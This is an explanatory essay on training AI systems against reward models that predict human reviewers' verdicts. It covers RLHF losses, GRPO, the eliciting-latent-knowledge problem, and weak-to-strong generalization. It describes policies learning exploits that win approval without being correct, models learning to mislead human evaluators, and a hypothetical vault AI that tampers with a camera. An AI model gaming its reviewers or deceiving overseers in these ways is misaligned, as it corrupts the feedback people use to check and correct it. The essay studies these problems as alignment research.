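# Training AI against models that predict human reviewers' verdicts

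## What is a simulated reviewer, and what is it trained to predict?

A simulated reviewer is a model that predicts a reviewer's verdict on an AI system's output. The reviewer is normally a person or a pool of people, and the verdict is an acceptance or rejection, a score, or a choice of the better of two outputs. Developers use the predicted verdicts mostly to train another model, called the policy, adjusting it so that its outputs get more favorable predicted verdicts. The policy can then learn from an approximation of human judgment without a person reading every output. The most familiar simulated reviewer is the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known through ChatGPT.

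*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to work on game playing and robotics by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries in 2020, and OpenAI's InstructGPT extended it to following instructions. Earlier, researchers often rewarded text-generating models by counting how many words their output shared with a reference text. Models trained that way sometimes produced barely fluent text that scored very well. Predicting human verdicts seemed to offer a solution, since a human reader would reject such text at once.

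### The shortage of review

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes a simulated reviewer as attractive when people can still judge models' outputs, but models produce them faster than people can read them. There may be only a few experts who can judge the outputs well, or evaluating one properly may take hours. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it needs a grade for every attempt, which came to roughly 100,000 grades in the paper's experiments.

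Labels from AI models are also cheaper than human ones. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the cost of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of one AI label at under a cent.

Some tasks don't need a reviewer. If a mathematics question has a known answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes answer keys from learned reward models by where the standard comes from and whether developers can reuse it. An answer that a person supplies for one task can't be used to grade another. A learned reward model is trained on past human judgments and can grade new outputs on new tasks, but nobody has checked whether those grades agree with what a person would have said.

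### Truth, verdict and prediction

For any output, we should distinguish the truth (whether it is actually good or correct), the verdict (what the reviewer says about it), and the predicted verdict (what the simulated reviewer predicts the reviewer would say). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) treats these as three separate rewards and notes that the reward used in training inherits the weaknesses of the human ratings it is based on.

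If "accept" and "correct" count as 1 and "reject" and "wrong" as 0, the error splits in two:

predicted verdict − truth = (predicted verdict − verdict) + (verdict − truth)

The first bracket is prediction error and the second is reviewer error. Suppose an answer is wrong and a hurried reviewer accepts it. If the simulated reviewer predicts acceptance, prediction error is 0 and reviewer error is 1. If it predicts rejection, the two errors cancel and the grade is right. But the simulated reviewer is trained to match the reviewer's verdicts, so predicting rejection counts as a mistake, and further training on the same reviewer's verdicts would tend to remove it. More data of the same kind can reduce prediction error but not reviewer error, because the reviewer's mistakes are part of what the simulated reviewer is trained to predict.

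In one experiment, Wen and colleagues measured the three quantities for programs written to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. The student reviewers had ten minutes per program, and a pilot study showed that they relied heavily on a few simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program. Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they imitated the reviewers with a rule that accepted a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

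The rule's output correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one student's verdicts and another's. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at 0.49, so the crude rule predicted the verdicts better than correctness did.

Much of the technical literature merges two of the three quantities. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines reward error as any difference between a proxy reward and a "ground truth" reward, and the field assumes that in RLHF this ground truth is whatever governs human preferences. That is mathematically convenient, but it leaves no place for a mistaken preference. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) keeps the distinction by listing problems with human feedback separately from problems with the reward model. It also points out that developers fit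 the reward model to approval, which a policy can get even when it doesn't deserve it.

The truth is not always available or well defined. A short story has no answer key, and a reader who prefers one poem to another isn't wrong. Even for factual tasks, researchers often establish the "truth" by asking better reviewers and giving them more time. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension task, for example, came from three to five people with no time limit. Many experiments instead use a strong language model as the standard, called a gold judge. Ye and Benton's "expert" was a version of Anthropic's Claude that stood in for a human. Its scores for the same piece of work varied between gradings, with a standard deviation of four to five points out of 100. Agreement with a gold judge shows that the prediction is good, but it is little evidence that the gold judge is right.

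### How developers make a simulated reviewer

The standard recipe starts from comparisons. A reviewer sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

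If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that the reviewer will choose A. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the predicted chance is 88%.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. They then adjust the whole to minimise this loss, averaged over all the recorded choices:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

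Using natural logarithms, the loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training to reduce this loss over many pairs raises the scores of the kinds of answers reviewers choose and lowers the scores of the rest.

This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so no particular score means "correct". The data don't supply such a score either because, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

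Comparisons also lose information about how much reviewers prefer one answer to another. The *Open Problems* survey gives an example in which reviewers always value one type of action at 1. They value another type at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits in the other 60% and value it at 0. The first type wins most comparisons, although the second is worth 4 on average even by the reviewers' own valuations. Reviewers can record how strongly they prefer an answer, as they did on an eight-point scale in some early work on Claude, but developers usually keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected before fitting the model.

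The single number also combines many influences on the verdict. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used. Only some of these concern whether the answer is good.

A more direct design predicts the score or the acceptance itself. The model is trained on individual answers, each with a label such as 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject", and learns to output the probability of a 1. It is a simulated reviewer only if a reviewer supplied the labels, because it then learns to predict approval. With labels from an answer key, the same architecture and loss would train it to predict correctness.

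Another kind of evaluator is the LLM judge. Developers give a language model the task, the answers and some instructions, and ask it for an explanation followed by a verdict. One widely used prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, includes instructions to compare the answers impartially, explain the comparison briefly, and avoid favouring an answer for its length or position. It contains nothing about any actual person's verdicts. An LLM judge with such a prompt applies its own reading of the instructions, and it becomes a simulated reviewer only when developers intend it to reproduce somebody's verdicts.

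*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the two approaches on the task of choosing a plan to repair the damage after an AI agent has done something harmful on a computer. An LLM judge with a written rubric has to rely on its general training to decide how much weight each criterion deserves, whereas a reward model trained on human choices between plans learns the weights from them.

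The approaches can also be combined. Ye and Benton tried three ways of bringing a weak grader closer to their expert:

- They had a strong model write a rubric from about ten of the expert's gradings.
- They put about five complete gradings into the weak grader's prompt as examples.
- They fine-tuned the weak grader on the expert's full written gradings, so that it learned to reproduce the reasoning along with the score.

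Lambert's rule of thumb is that preference labels from humans are noisy but have little bias, while labels from AI have little noise but more bias. Bias is probably worse for a policy in training, because random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of outputs, while a steady preference for, say, confident answers rewards the same habit every time.

### A pool of raters or one person

Most reward models simulate a group of reviewers rather than one person. Developers pool comparisons from many annotators and fit a single score to them. Pooling lets the other annotators outvote one person's lapse of attention, but it doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share. For example, the *Open Problems* survey mentions that annotators who have to select text that meets certain constraints may come to favour evasive answers with little substance.

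It also hides disagreement. The same survey reports that in three well-known projects, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. When two people disagree about a pair of answers, no single prediction can match both verdicts.

Suppose five of ten raters always accept a blunt answer and the other five always reject it. A model that predicts 50% acceptance is exactly right about the pool, but its prediction doesn't show how any individual rater would judge the answer. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that a judge can similarly match the overall result and still diverge from every demographic group within it. The study therefore compares a judge's predictions with the full spread of each group's labels, since an average can hide a split.

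Predicting one person's verdicts requires data about that person. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) supply that data without retraining the language model, by putting one, two, four or eight of an evaluator's past verdicts in its prompt. The model is then shown a new pair of answers and predicts whether the evaluator would prefer one of them. If so, it predicts which one in response to a second prompt. Splitting the question this way keeps "neutral" as a possible verdict, whereas many preference datasets drop neutral verdicts.

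Some versions of the prompt add a log of how the evaluator moved through the task on screen. Others add the evaluator's commentary, which He and colleagues recorded while the evaluator watched a replay of the session. For each evaluator, they kept 60 verdicts out of the prompts and counted how many the model predicted correctly. This measures how often the model agrees with that evaluator, whether or not the evaluator was right.

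The right target depends on the developer's purpose. A company that wants a product most users like has reason to predict the pool's verdicts. If it wants to extend one trusted expert's judgment to a million outputs, it needs a model that predicts that expert, and high accuracy at predicting the consensus is weak evidence that a model will do so.

### From predicted verdicts to a trained policy

The simplest way to use a simulated reviewer is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the simulated reviewer scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The harm-recovery system chooses its plan this way. A variant called rejection sampling also trains the policy on the highest-scoring answers, often chosen from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

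In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the simulated reviewer scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's internal numbers. This makes answers that score better than expected more likely and answers that score worse less likely. The process repeats over thousands of batches.

The algorithm needs some idea of what to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and which Ye and Benton used, gets it from a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

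advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the policy more likely to give the first answer and less likely to give the last. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a small difference in predicted approval count as much as a large one. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, partly for this reason.

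When all four answers are wrong, an answer key gives them all zero, and because the scoring is relative, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A simulated reviewer will nearly always rate one of the wrong answers above the others, and the policy then moves toward that answer.

To keep track of how much training has changed a policy, researchers use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). It compares the probabilities that the trained policy P and the starting policy Q give to each possible output:

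KL(P‖Q) = sum over outputs of P(output) × log(P(output) / Q(output))

The divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically. If a policy can give only two answers and training moves it from giving each half the time to giving them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. If the favoured answer had started at 1% and risen to 90%, the divergence would be about 3.8. The divergence grows fastest when a policy begins to frequently produce outputs that it almost never produced before.

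Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point from the predicted score during training, which keeps the policy close to that starting point. Researchers also use the divergence to measure how far optimisation has gone. It measures only the size of the change, which doesn't determine whether the policy got better or worse.

### A worked example

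An invented example shows why the two errors need separate names. A policy answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. The reviewer accepts 38 of the right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so the approval rate is 56%. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts, is 18 out of 60, or 30%. At this stage, the simulated reviewer predicts every verdict correctly.

During training, the policy then learns an exploit, a kind of output that gets approved without having the quality that approval is meant to indicate, such as a confident tone with a plausible citation. The policy still gets 40 questions right, but the simulated reviewer now accepts 54 of its wrong answers, and predicted approval rises to 92%. The change in the real reviewer's approval depends on whether the exploit also works on that reviewer.

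| | Before training | After, if the exploit works on both | After, if it works only on the simulated reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Predicted approval | 56% | 92% | 92% |
| Reviewer's approval | 56% | 92% | 56% |
| Wrong answers the reviewer accepts | 18 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Reviewer's false-positive rate | 30% | 90% | 30% |

If the exploit works only on the simulated reviewer, it causes prediction error, which a few dozen fresh reviews would expose because the human reviewer would keep rejecting answers that the model predicted they would accept. If it also works on the human reviewer, fresh reviews would be reassuring, because prediction error would still be zero. In that case, approval rises from 56% to 92% while accuracy stays at 40%. The chance that an approved answer is right falls from 68% before training to 41%, about what one would get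 by ignoring the reviewer. Only a check that does not depend on this reviewer's judgment would reveal that drop.

Human evaluators have shown a milder form of the same pattern. Wen and colleagues trained policies with ordinary RLHF methods and had people judge the answers, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Across three set-ups, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely increased.

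## Does learning to predict verdicts teach a model what is true?

A simulated reviewer is trained only to match the human reviewer's verdicts, whether or not they are correct. It can still learn a good deal about what is true, because reviewers are often right and because the underlying language model contains a lot of knowledge before this training begins. The key question is how it grades the answers that the human reviewer misjudges.

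### What the loss rewards

Take a model that outputs q, the predicted probability that the reviewer will accept an answer. Developers usually train such a model on the log loss, which is −log q when the reviewer accepts and −log(1 − q) when the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer accepts a certain kind of answer with probability p, the average loss on that kind is

average loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

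The slope of this expression in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs the reviewer's actual acceptance rate. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same log loss applied to choices between two answers, so it is also lowest when predictions match how often reviewers prefer one to the other.

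Suppose a hurried reviewer accepts 80% of the wrong answers that come with a plausible citation. A model that predicts 0.8 for these answers has an average loss of 0.50 (using natural logarithms), all of it due to the reviewer's inconsistency. A model that detects that the answers are wrong and predicts 0.01 has an average loss of 3.69. The difference of 3.19 is the KL divergence between the reviewer's behaviour and the second model's prediction. Further training would push the second model's predictions toward 0.8, even though 0.01 better reflects that the answers are wrong.

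### Random and systematic mistakes

Random slips do much less harm. If misclicks reverse 20% of an otherwise perfect reviewer's verdicts, the reviewer accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The best predictor then gives right answers 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so a policy trained on these predictions still moves toward right answers.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 70% of right answers in plain prose and 80% of wrong answers with a citation. The best predictor of the reviewer's verdicts ranks these wrong answers above the right ones, and collecting more verdicts only makes its estimates of the two acceptance rates more precise.

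Whether a reviewer's mistake counts as random depends on what the model is given. If a reviewer grows lenient late in the day, the resulting mistakes appear random if the model is given only the answers. But the model can learn a reviewer's tendency to favor answers with citations, because the citations appear in the answers.

Neural networks can learn from very noisy labels as long as the correct label is at least slightly more common than any particular wrong one. An image classifier, for example, can learn to read handwritten digits even if its training data contain twenty random labels for every correct one. With ten digits, the correct one gets about 3 of the 21 labels and each of the others about 2. Human mistakes are systematic rather than random, and on the answers that fool most reviewers the wrong verdict is the most common one. Neural networks' tolerance of noisy labels is therefore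 a weaker reason to discount reviewer error than some people think.

This reply settles what a perfect predictor would do. Real training uses limited data, starts from a pretrained model and often stops early, so a model may learn the truth first and the reviewer's habits later, or never. The argument also covers only predictions about the kinds of answers that the reviewer has judged.

### The diamond and the camera

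The best-known treatment of that second gap is a thought experiment by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond:

1. A predictor learns to forecast what the vault's camera will show. It takes the video so far and a planned sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and outputs the video that would follow.
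2. People judge the forecast videos, and another model learns to predict their judgments. This is a simulated reviewer.
3. A search procedure tries many plans and carries out one whose forecast video gets a good predicted judgment.
4. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and its forecast video would look just as good as that of a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

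The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" (A reward model is built in a similar way.) People supply the training answers, but only for situations simple enough that they can be sure what happened. The researchers hope the reporter will still answer correctly in situations that people can't follow.

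Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the forecast video to predict what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the video shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
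| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with reliable answers. The reporters agree on both, so they have the same loss. They differ in the third row, where the person is fooled. If the training data included a case like the third, labeled with the person's answer, the human simulator would have the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues set such mistakes aside for most of their report because they want to show that the problem exists even without them. The verdicts used for reward models contain many mistakes, so the problem is worse for an ordinary simulated reviewer, because its training favors the human simulator.

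Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem for each situation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the data don't determine whether the model learns to predict correctness or the engineer's opinion. The two predictions differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

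Under their first theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every "robustly capable" agent ends up reproducing the evaluator's judgment. Under the second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, the agent may still end up reproducing the evaluator's judgment.

A "robustly capable" agent acts optimally under every possible change to the environment, which no real model does. The second theorem also assumes that training favours no robustly capable agent over another, whereas real training favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty but gives no estimate of how often dishonesty would result.

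### Two remedies and how they fail

An obvious remedy is to get better labels. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer then gives the wrong answer in training, which favours the direct translator.

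Their counterexample is a reporter that reasons with human concepts but more thoroughly than any observer, checking all hundred weaknesses. It fits the operator's labels perfectly but would miss an attack based on some property of transistors that no human understands. Better labels thus make the reporter reliable on a wider range of cases, but it can still be wrong beyond that range.

Other remedies try to favour the direct translator by some feature other than its answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for such ideas, and its *ELK prize results* sort most of the 197 entries by the counterexample that defeats them. One prize-winning idea was to require continuity, by penalising a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's internal state barely changes. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the untouched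 room. The screen takes 1 second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and leaves no trace on the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the direct translator describes them in nearly the same way, but the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there".

The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters its internal state but can reverse the facts it describes. An honest reporter's answers must then also change abruptly, so the penalty may fall on the honest reporter instead of the dishonest one.

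ARC considers a proposal defeated if it can describe any plausible case, however unusual, in which the proposal fails. That standard suits a search for a method that works in the worst case, but the resulting counterexamples are weak evidence about what today's training usually produces.

### A reporter that reasons for itself

The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator is a problem because the reporter works out its answers from the same inputs that the predictor receives, and ignores what the predictor has already worked out. Reasoning like a human is just one way of doing this. On this reading, the problem has nothing to do with a wish to look good to people.

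The post argues that if all the training answers were correct, a model would be more likely to learn "figure out the answer" than "predict what people think", because predicting what people think takes an extra step. The model would still fail on hard questions, because training on questions people can answer wouldn't teach it to go further than people can. The predictor could go further because it learned from sensor data that nobody had to label.

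Whether training finds the translator then depends largely on how complicated translation is. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which has a fixed size, while a translator's size depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, even counting the people in a room takes a long translation, and reasoning from the video as a human would may be simpler. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues conclude that a penalty on complexity would not reliably select the translator.

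The two readings predict different mistakes. A reporter that merely lacks ability should make its own mistakes on hard questions, whereas a simulator should give the same wrong answers as the reviewer. The post concedes that the more human bias the training data show, the more likely a model is to predict what people think. Reward models learn from biased verdicts, so I would first check whether they copy reviewers' particular mistakes, which researchers have measured.

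### Students of a weak supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of a fallible human. They trained this supervisor on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their main measure was

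performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, so it would recover none of the gap.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered only about 10%. The "correct" labels in the ChatGPT task were human preferences, so the result shows how well a student can recover people's verdicts from a weaker model's predictions of them. It doesn't show that a reward model can learn what is true when those verdicts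 are wrong.

Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer, to see how far students copied mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Agreement above that level requires shared mistakes, and students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had gone through the training data once, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. This timing fits the log-loss argument. On the language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained on unlimited data would imitate the supervisor perfectly.

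Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Adding a training term that strengthened the student's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, reduced copying further. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

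Burns and colleagues ran another experiment that is relevant to the objection from label noise. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. The supervisors could use only some of the features. The student, which was trained on a supervisor's labels, could use all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. But when the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. The labels were equally accurate in both cases, so the student's improvement came from the change in the pattern of mistakes.

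In another test, writing the supervisor's opinion into each question made copying trivial, and the average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

These 2023 experiments used models that newer ones have long surpassed, and the supervisors were small models rather than people. Burns and colleagues warn that their student models may have lacked ready-made features for imitating a small model, while future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text expressing what people believe, including their misconceptions. I suspect this makes human mistakes easier to copy than those of a small network, in which case the experiments are somewhat too optimistic.

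Later work has not removed the problem. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found that models trained on unreliable demonstrations learned to imitate the errors. A further round of preference training, using a method that learns directly from comparisons, did not work when the comparisons were unreliable too. Using the feedback to correct the training examples worked better, including in a setting with more realistic human errors.

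*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a student model trained on new pictures labeled by a supervisor that relies partly on misleading cues. For example, the supervisor might tell cows from camels partly by the background, because most cows in its training data stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. In the paper's mathematical model, a student with enough labels always beats the supervisor if unusual pictures, such as cows in deserts, are equally common in the supervisor's and student's training data. If the shares differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to improve on the supervisor even with unlimited labels. Experiments on image benchmarks supported this pattern. The student did better after retraining on the examples it was most confident about.

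### Models that err only for Bob

A model whose outputs reproduce someone's mistakes may still represent the truth internally. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions.

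They then trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones, using only Alice's prompts. On Bob's prompts, where the model's outputs were wrong, the best method still recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. The figure was 75% when the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The truth was clearest in the middle layers, and probes on later layers carried over to Bob's prompts less predictably.

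So a network can learn a reviewer's mistakes without losing the information needed to correct them. But these models also trained on Alice's correct answers and had to distinguish the two characters, so representing the truth helped them fit the training data. A reward model that learns only from Bob's verdicts doesn't have that pressure to represent the truth, though it does start with knowledge from pretraining. And in ordinary use a reward model's score comes from its final output, which in these experiments followed Bob.

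Researchers have begun to use this internal information in training. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to determine which of a weak supervisor's labels to trust. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on evaluators of varying quality, then asks it for outputs that would suit an ideal evaluator.

### When the truth is easier to learn, and when the reviewer is

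Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for a simple class of learners. They assume a linear student and measure error by its average square. In the main case, the student's error has two parts:

student's error = the part of the truth that the student can't represent + the part of the supervisor's error that it can

The student filters out the mistakes it cannot represent and inherits the rest in full. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending only on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest mistakes. Finding out which case holds requires some correct labels, because no number of unlabelled examples is enough to tell.

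A student that could represent everything would learn every mistake in its labels, as in the log-loss argument. The finding that larger students copied less is compatible with this, because those students had limited data and started with useful knowledge from pretraining, whereas Li and Cai describe a linear learner that has fully learned its labels. Their assumptions don't cover fine-tuning a whole language model.

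Pretraining also makes some features more prominent than others, and the prominent ones are easier to learn. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting true answers out of a language model without reliable labels for the task. Each mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. When they added a note that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2.

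Nearly all the methods sorted political statements by the speaker's leaning, even when the prompt asked which statements were factually correct. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on a reviewer's labels, so this is indirect evidence about reward models. It does suggest that whether somebody agrees with a statement can be a more prominent feature than whether it is true.

A personal quirk is different, because a model doesn't learn it in pretraining. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used an invented judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. A method that labels data without human help did no better than chance at picking this judge's favourites, since what a model has learned about good poems doesn't favour mentions of the sun. A model trained on the judge's verdicts would probably learn the rule quickly, because the word appears in the text of the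 preferred poems.

A model therefore learns the truth more easily when it already represents the truth clearly and the reviewer's mistakes have no pattern visible in the answers, as when a reviewer sometimes misclicks on simple arithmetic. It learns to predict the reviewer's judgments more easily when a simple feature predicts the verdict and the truth is hard to work out. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, for example, two easy tests were enough to predict the student reviewers' approval fairly well. A model can predict their verdict on a program without working out whether the program handles the harder cases.

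## How accurately can a model predict one particular reviewer?

A simulated reviewer can copy a person's mistakes only to the extent that it can predict that person's verdicts. In the most direct test so far, language models that had seen a few of a reviewer's past verdicts chose among three possible verdicts for each new item and were right about half the time. That is better than chance, but hardly better than always guessing the reviewer's most common verdict. Models predict a group's average opinion much more accurately.

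### Yardsticks for accuracy

Suppose a reviewer compares two answers and can prefer A, prefer B or call them equal. Random guessing gets a third of these verdicts right. Always predicting the reviewer's most common verdict sets a higher baseline. If the reviewer calls 60% of pairs equal, always predicting "equal" is right 60% of the time, and a model with 55% accuracy does worse. This constant guess would be useless as a reward because it gives every answer the same score, but a model that can't beat its accuracy may have learned very little about how this reviewer tells answers apart.

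Another standard is how accurately the consensus of other reviewers on the same pair predicts the reviewer's verdict. A model that does no better than the consensus may only be predicting what people in general think. Developers can't normally use the consensus itself to predict verdicts, because several people would have to judge every output.

People are not very good at inferring someone else's preferences either, at least when they have only a description of that person. When GPT-4 and human judges tried this in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time and the humans 63.3%. On the cases where GPT-4 was most certain, it was right 79.2% of the time, against 71.4% for the humans.

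The usual upper limit on accuracy is the person's own consistency, which researchers measure by asking the same questions again later and counting how many answers stay the same.

### Why 85% of the ceiling is not 85% accuracy

The best-known figure in this field comes from surveys. In 2024, Park and colleagues collected two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had a language model answer questions as each person would, with the interview transcript in its prompt. Researchers often call such a model a digital twin. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports that the twins reproduced answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, "85% as accurately as participants replicate their own answers two weeks later". Later writers sometimes omit the comparison with participants' own consistency. *Silicon Reviewers*, a proposal by Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj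 to simulate panels that award research grants, mentions "85% accuracy modeling individual behavior", which is probably the same figure.

Suppose a reviewer accepts or rejects 100 answers, judges them all again two weeks later, and gives the same verdict on 80. A model that matches 68 of the original verdicts has an accuracy of 68%. Dividing that by the reviewer's own consistency of 80% gives a normalised accuracy of 85%. If the reviewer originally accepted 65 of the answers, a program that always predicts acceptance has a normalised accuracy of 81%.

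A model can match a reviewer's verdicts more often than the reviewer matches their own. Suppose a reviewer has a settled opinion of every answer but gives the opposite verdict at random 10% of the time. Two rounds of verdicts agree when the reviewer slips in neither or in both, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that knows the settled opinions matches either round 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy (accuracy divided by self-consistency) is 0.9/0.82, or about 110%. But a reviewer who remembers the first round will look more consistent than they are, which lowers the normalised score.

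Much of the 85% also comes from facts a person shares with many others. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts the normalised score of twins given only demographic details at about 70%, so the interview added about 15 points. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives newer figures for the same sample of people: 0.83 with the interview, 0.86 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.74 with demographics alone. On economic games the score was 0.66.

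Later studies have often used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions over four rounds. *Synthetic Personalities* reports an accuracy of about 0.72 for twins built from it, or 0.88 after normalising for the participants' own consistency, which was therefore about 0.82 (0.72 / 0.88).

Even 0.72 doesn't mean that the twins got 72% of the answers exactly right. For questions with more than two possible answers, *Twin-2K-500* (2025) gives partial credit for near misses. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compared twins with their human counterparts in 19 studies, uses the formula

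accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

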